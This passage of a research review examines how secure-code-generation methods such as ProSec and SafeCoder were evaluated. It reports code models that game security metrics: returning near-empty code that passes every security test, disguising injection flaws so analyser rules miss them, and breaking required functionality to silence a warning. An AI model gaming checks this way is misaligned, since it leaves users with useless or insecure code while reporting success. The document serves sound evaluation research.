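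*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) describes an extreme case involving CodeGuard+, a technique that restricts what a model can write during generation. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, an open code model, wrote a vulnerable program without CodeGuard+, but with it returned only the package imports and a function declaration. This fragment does nothing, but it passes every security test and so raises the method's security score.

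ProSec's utility tests show that its main models did not learn to leave out most of their code in general, because such models would also fail HumanEval. But as in SafeCoder's evaluation, the utility tasks are separate from the security tasks. A model could still solve ordinary problems while writing evasive or broken programs for the security tasks, which have no unit tests to catch them.

### The same analyser for training and grading

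The code repository for *ProSec* confirms that its pipeline uses the Insecure Code Detector both to find vulnerable programs and to check the repairs. CyberSecEval uses the same detector to build its test tasks and grade the answers. The same set of rules therefore influences the model's training, the content of the test, and the grading.

This matters because the detector makes mistakes. Meta's team checked it by hand on 50 generated programs in each of eight languages. About 96% of the programs it flagged were insecure, and it caught 79% of the insecure ones. At that rate, the detector would miss about a fifth of insecure programs, and ProSec's training would give the model no signal to correct them.

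A rough calculation shows how this could affect the result for Phi-3-mini. Of 1,000 programs from the released model, the detector flags 506, of which about 485 are insecure. If the detector catches 79% of insecure programs, there are about 614 in total, and it misses 129. After ProSec, it flags 335, of which about 321 are insecure. If the number of missed programs stays at 129, the new total is 450. In that case, the number of flagged programs falls by 34%, but the number of insecure programs falls by only 27%.

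The true fall in vulnerabilities could be larger than the measured one if the model also learned to avoid weaknesses the rules don't cover, or smaller if it learned to write the same mistakes in a form the rules don't match. For example, a rule may look for `os.system` called with a string that the program has assembled from parts. A model could assemble the string in a separate helper function, which would avoid the warning but leave the command just as open to injection. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the pipeline accepts any repair that removes the warning, so disguised mistakes can enter the training data as preferred answers.

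*Static Analysis Guidance* offers the best evidence of how large this effect can be, though it gave models warnings while they wrote code rather than training them. One of its benchmarks, RiskyPy, is like CyberSecEval in drawing its tasks from situations in which analysers raise warnings. Guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without analyser warnings in all 12 comparisons, but when the researchers used an independent judge of security, they found a significant improvement in only two.

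In the clearest case, guidance cut the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs that Semgrep flagged from 74.0% to 1.4%. But the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 31.5% to 27.4%, largely because the repairs broke many programs.

The independent judge was a language model, and security is hard to judge even for people. On a sample of 50 programs, two experts agreed 66% of the time, and the judge agreed with each of them slightly more often. Any single verdict is uncertain, but the gap between 12 and two is hard to attribute to the judge's errors alone.

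Models can also follow a mistaken warning at the expense of the task. On another benchmark in the same study, each program had to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep flagged the setting that allowed this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Attacks on the resulting servers failed because the servers were unreachable. If ProSec's target model made such a repair, the broken program would pass the detector and become a preferred answer.

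The shared detector also complicates the comparison with SafeCoder, which used CodeQL both to select its training data and to grade its own test. On that test, CodeLlama-7B with SafeCoder wrote secure code 91.2% of the time. On ProSec's test, which uses the other detector, 57.1% of its programs passed. The tasks also differ, so the change of detector may not explain the whole gap. Still, each method scored high on a test graded by the same tool used to build its training data. A fairer comparison would use a third tool or, better, real attacks on running programs.

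### CodeLlama's changing score

The main security result in *ProSec* changed twice between the first version and the published one. In November 2024, *ProSec* reported models 29.2% to 35.5% more secure than those trained with previous work. In February 2025, the range became 25.2% to 91.4% because the reported vulnerable code ratio for CodeLlama was only 3.46%. In June 2025, that ratio was 26.04% and the range was 25.2% to 35.4%. The abstract on the ICML page gives the same range.

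ProSec's ratio for CodeLlama rose from 3.46% in the February version to 26.04% in the June version. On 694 tasks with one program each, that is an increase from 24 flagged programs to 181. The baseline seems to have stayed the same, since an improvement of 91.4% that ends at 3.46% must start from about 40%, which is the ratio for SafeCoder's data in the final version. The lower end of the range did not change either, so the revision appears to concern ProSec's own result for CodeLlama.

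The final paper, the ICML page and the code repository don't explain why the scores differ. The CodeLlama checkpoint the researchers released has "step-400" in its name, which matches the 400 training steps listed in the final paper. Anyone with a suitable GPU could run the benchmark on this checkpoint to see which score it reproduces. Until someone does, the June figure is the one to cite, because it is the most recent and the one the researchers published at ICML.

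## A retest that checked whether the secure code works, and the methods that followed

ProSec's experiments did not show whether the programs counted as secure also worked. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) retested ProSec and SafeCoder in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, scoring every program for both security and function. They were comparing the two methods with their own, SecCoderX, so they had an interest in the outcome.

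### One score for security and function

The retest uses CyberSecEval, which ProSec's own test also used, and CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks covering 31 CWEs. CWEval's tests run each program to check that it gives the right result for valid input and withstands an attack. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a CWEval task that asks for a JavaScript function to store a user's text in an HTTP header. If the function accepts line breaks, an attacker can add headers. But a function that accepts only a single language code such as `en-US` also fails, because it rejects the valid list `en-US, en;q=0.9`.

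CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, read each task and program and rate how well the program did the task from 0 to 5. They divided the rating by five to get a function score between 0 and 1. On CWEval, the function score is the fraction of unit tests that the program passes.

The effective safety rate combines the two measurements:

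$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \cdot s_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, $f_i$ is the function score of the program for task *i*, and $s_i$ is 1 if the benchmark finds that program secure and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model writes four versions of the directory tool from the earlier example:

| Program | Function score | Secure | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists any directory without a shell | 1 | Yes | 1 |
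| Lists only directories with simple names | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Declares a function and leaves it empty | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lists any directory through a shell | 1 | No | 0 |

The safety rate, the share of programs that are secure, is 75%, and the average function score is 62.5%. The effective safety rate is 1.5/4, or 37.5%. Multiplying the safety rate by the average function score would give 47%, which is too high because one of the secure programs does nothing.

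### What happened to the ProSec models

The retest gave these results for CodeLlama-7B, in percent:

| CodeLlama-7B | CyberSecEval: safety | Function | Effective | CWEval: safety | Function | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 64.45 | 36.29 | 20.96 | 23.53 | 42.49 | 18.96 |
| ProSec | 77.00 | 13.91 | 9.64 | 15.96 | 27.39 | 13.56 |
| SafeCoder | 79.06 | 25.85 | 18.70 | 21.01 | 35.91 | 15.60 |
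| SecCoderX | 73.56 | 38.64 | 25.81 | 24.37 | 44.87 | 18.07 |

On CyberSecEval, ProSec again reduced the number of warnings, but the function score fell from 36.29% to 13.91%, or from about 1.8 to 0.7 on the judge's five-point scale. The effective safety rate fell by more than half. SafeCoder's rate was also lower than the untreated model's, but nearly twice ProSec's.

Dividing the effective rate by the safety rate gives the average function score of the secure programs. This was 33% for the untreated model and 13% for ProSec. The average for programs the detector flagged also fell, from 43% to 19%, so the loss of function was not limited to programs in which the model avoided a weakness.

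On CWEval, even ProSec's plain safety rate fell, from 23.53% to 15.96%. Broken code probably explains much of this, because CWEval, unlike a static analyser, scores a program that fails to build as both non-functional and insecure. ProSec's working programs may therefore not have become easier to attack. A rough check is the share of the total function score that came from secure programs. It rose from 45% to 50% for CodeLlama, but fell from 51% to 48% and from 55% to 51% for two Qwen2.5-Coder models. These changes are small and go in both directions, so the CWEval results don't clearly show that ProSec made working code more secure.

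The effective rates of the Qwen models fell on both benchmarks:

| Effective safety rate (%) | Untreated | ProSec | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CyberSecEval | 26.49 | 14.35 | 22.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CWEval | 30.39 | 11.80 | 16.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CyberSecEval | 31.98 | 16.06 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CWEval | 32.91 | 24.99 | 15.96 |

Wu and colleagues also measured ordinary coding ability on HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but many more unit tests. ProSec lowered pass@1 from 75.00% to 68.84% for the 3B model and from 79.88% to 59.51% for the 7B model. For CodeLlama, pass@1 stayed at 25.98%, but pass@10, the share of problems the model solves at least once in ten attempts, fell from 57.32% to 34.76%.

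These two results are compatible. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the number that CodeLlama solved at least once fell from 94 to 57. The total number of successful attempts stayed the same, so the average solved problem went from about 4.5 to 7.5 successes in ten attempts. The model had become more consistent in both its successes and its failures. A developer who asks once would notice no difference on average, but one who asks again after a failure would be less likely to get a working answer. ProSec's utility score uses pass@1, so it would not reflect this loss.

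### How far to trust the retest

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B are the weakest evidence against ProSec. ProSec's researchers had not released a version of this model trained with their method, so Wu and colleagues trained one themselves, using the data that ProSec had generated for CodeLlama. A central part of ProSec's design is that a model learns from its own mistakes and repairs, but this one learned from CodeLlama's. That may partly explain its 20-point loss on HumanEval+.

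The language model judge is another possible source of error. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of its ratings by hand and found the "vast majority" correct, but give no exact figure. They also say the judge ranks the methods much as CWEval's unit tests do. This holds fully for CodeLlama and the 3B model. For the 7B model, the judge rates SafeCoder well above ProSec on functionality, but ProSec does better on the unit tests.

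CWEval has only 119 tasks, and ProSec's safety rate of 14.56% for the 3B model doesn't match a whole number of them, since 17 tasks would be 14.29% and 18 would be 15.13%. Perhaps the evaluation left out some answers that it could not process. Still, ProSec's function score fell on both benchmarks for all three models, and CWEval doesn't use a language model or a static analyser for grading, so an error by the judge cannot explain the CWEval results.

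The CodeLlama results deserve the most weight, because prosecalign had released a trained version of that model. If Wu and colleagues used it, as seems likely, their result also bears on the question of CodeLlama's changing score. They found warnings in 23.00% of its programs, close to the 26.04% that ProSec reported in June 2025 and far from the 3.46% it reported in February. The comparison is rough, because the model without ProSec training also had warnings in fewer programs in the retest, 35.55% compared with 52.04%.

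Some of ProSec's utility measurements may also be unreliable. The ProSec paper reports a score of 10.61% on Python HumanEval for the untreated Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, while Wu and colleagues measured 75.00% on HumanEval+, which should be harder. That gap is too large to be chance. It probably comes from the test set-up, such as a prompt format that didn't suit the model or a script that failed to extract the code from its answers. If so, ProSec's test for this model mostly measured something other than coding ability, and damage to that ability could have gone unnoticed.

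But the low score is from the untreated model, so it doesn't show that ProSec damaged anything, and it covers only one model in one language. For CodeLlama, the retest agrees with the ProSec paper that pass@1 on ordinary problems held up. The utility pairs may well have worked there, but they don't protect the tasks where mistakes are likely. On those tasks, the model learns to prefer repairs that no unit test has checked, and the function scores fell most on tasks of this kind.

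### SafeCoder's secure code often did not run

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found a similar problem with SafeCoder, though they did not test ProSec. They asked a SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B to write ten programs for each of 67 Python tasks, which had unit tests for both function and security. CodeQL rated 64.8% of the 670 expected programs secure. In the unit tests, 37.0% did not run properly and only 3.0% were both secure and working.

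The study describes the 37.0% as a share of the "secure" outputs, but its tables give it as a share of all expected outputs. CodeQL rated only 8.7% of the expected programs insecure, so programs it rated secure must account for at least 28.3 of the 37.0 percentage points. At least 44% of SafeCoder's "secure" programs are therefore non-functional. The study also reports a stricter figure of 10.2% for programs that pass the unit tests and satisfy every analyser. This can't be right, because adding requirements cannot raise the share above 3.0%.

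SafeCoder may not have caused all of these failures. Tessa and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens, which could cut off longer programs, and their comparison didn't include CodeLlama without SafeCoder's training. The result is therefore better evidence against grading with CodeQL alone than against SafeCoder's training. They also found that rewording the comments in a prompt can make the generated code less secure.

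### Training that tries to keep the code working

One way to limit the damage is to change the loss. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces localized preference optimization, which adds a mask *m* like SafeCoder's to the SimPO loss that ProSec uses. With $y_w$ as the secure program and $y_l$ as the vulnerable one, it computes:

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\sum_t m^w_t \log P(y_{w,t}) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_t m^l_t \log P(y_{l,t})\right]$$

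$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma) - \alpha\sum_t (1-m^w_t)\log P(y_{w,t})$$

Each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The first part of the loss is SimPO applied only to the code that differs. The second is ordinary training on the rest of the secure answer, including a short explanation of the weakness. The model learns to write this explanation before the program.

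GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 10,000 Python pairs covering 431 CWEs. On the benchmark SecurityEval, the share of StarCoder2-7B's programs with a security warning fell from 56.3% to 11.4%. Without the mask, it fell only to 32.0%, about the same as with ordinary training on the secure answers. HumanEval pass@1 rose from 33.2% to 38.9%.

The second part of the loss was essential for utility. Without it, the warning rate fell further, to 8.0%, but pass@1 dropped to 27.4%. The researchers found that a model trained this way tends to write code that analysers cannot parse and may therefore report as secure. Their experiments, like ProSec's, used the same analysers to clean the training data and to grade the security tests, which did not check whether the code worked. The 11.4% may therefore be too favourable.

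SecCoderX replaces the fixed training pairs with online reinforcement learning, which ProSec named as future work. The model writes ten programs for each task, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring programs more likely. The updated model writes the next programs, so training can respond to new mistakes.

A second model, with 8 billion parameters, judges security. Wu and colleagues trained it on collections of real vulnerabilities, and they tell it which CWE to look for in each program. A secure program earns 2 points. To discourage empty or broken answers, the reward also compares each program with the one that the original model wrote for the same task:

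$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The format reward is 1 for a correctly marked code block. The length reward $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original. Programs 30% to 50% shorter get a mild penalty, and larger deviations get −2. $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures structural similarity from 0 to 1. A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 7.6 points, and an insecure one of normal length earns 2. An almost empty answer that counts as secure but has no similarity gets −3, so the model scores higher with an insecure program of normal length.

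SecCoderX raised the effective safety rate on CyberSecEval by 3.0 to 5.3 points for the three models. On CWEval, the rate rose by 3.9 points for the 3B model and 1.4 for the 7B model, but fell from 18.96% to 18.07% for CodeLlama. CWEval has 119 tasks, so a change of one or two points could easily be chance. SecCoderX seems to avoid most of the damage that ProSec did in this test, but the evidence that it makes more programs both secure and useful is modest.

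Its security judge is also unreliable. On four collections of labelled code, it flagged 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but only 59% of its warnings were correct. Similarity to the original is a rough substitute for running the code, because one wrong line can break a program while leaving its structure almost unchanged.

### Teaching the model to think about security first

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) train such models to consider security in that reasoning without being reminded. They searched an existing coding dataset and found 1,327 tasks in which a vulnerability could arise. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solved each one under detailed instructions to list the relevant CWEs, draft the code and revise it. They then trained the target model on the tasks and the teacher's reasoning and code,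 leaving out the instructions.

This raised the CWEval score of QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, from 48.2% to 62.2%. The score is the share of programs that both work and are secure. Because CWEval runs the code, the gain is stronger evidence than a fall in warnings. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than 100 dollars. The method needs a teacher that can already avoid the weaknesses. Scores on ordinary coding tests changed by −6.8% to +2%.

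People who use a commercial model usually can't train it, but they can change its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each request. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes tasks likely to cause mistakes, as ProSec does, but uses them to improve the system prompt. It describes ProSec as the closest earlier work and criticizes its fine-tuning as expensive and likely to degrade the model's other abilities, a criticism that the retest supports.

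SecureForge first collects harmless-sounding requests for which the model writes code that Semgrep flags. It then rewords each request step by step to make the set more varied. If a new wording leads to flagged code at least as often as the old one, SecureForge keeps it. If it does so half as often, SecureForge keeps it half the time. SecureForge then gives the failures to a language model, which repeatedly revises the system prompt.

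The revised prompts reduced vulnerabilities by up to 48%, while the share of programs that passed their unit tests stayed about the same or rose. A plain request for secure code reduced vulnerabilities less. Even when the request named the relevant CWEs, leading models still wrote flagged code 23% of the time. SecureForge improves on ProSec's experiments by measuring function and security on the same programs. But it covers only Python, a language model wrote the unit tests, and it uses Semgrep both to guide the prompt revisions and to evaluate the resulting code.

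### How a current model does

Al Mamun and Uddin tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, on all 119 CWEval tasks in October 2026. With a plain prompt that didn't mention security, 81.2% of its programs both worked and were secure. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an older open model, scored 48.6% under the same conditions. CodeLlama's scores in the retest are lower still, even though the effective safety rate gives partial credit and Al Mamun and Uddin's measure does not.

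Sonnet's remaining failures were mostly programs that didn't work. It wrote working programs 84.7% of the time, and about 4% of those failed the security tests, compared with 29.2% for the four open models in the study.

The two researchers also tested SecGent, a system that needs no additional training. It looks up CWE entries relevant to a task, writes tests for function and security before any code exists, and has the model repair programs that fail. It accepts a repair only if results improve on one kind of test and get no worse on the other. With SecGent, Sonnet's rate rose to 92.1%. Across all five models, most of the useful repairs fixed broken programs rather than security holes in working ones.

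Simply asking for secure code still leads to fewer working programs, even with a strong model. In a smaller comparison on 48 of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5 worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Asking for secure code as well as working code raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working ones from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working barely changed.

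CWEval's tasks have been public since 2025, so a recent model may have seen some of them in training. They are also single functions, and code in whole projects is probably harder to secure. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on real feature requests in which an agent using the older Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. In *PRECEPT*'s own experiments, three coding agents running on the open model Qwen3.6 repaired 85.7% of their vulnerabilities after seeing a failed security test. In a new session, they made the same type of mistake 26.7% of the time, almost as often as agents that had never made the repair (27.5%).
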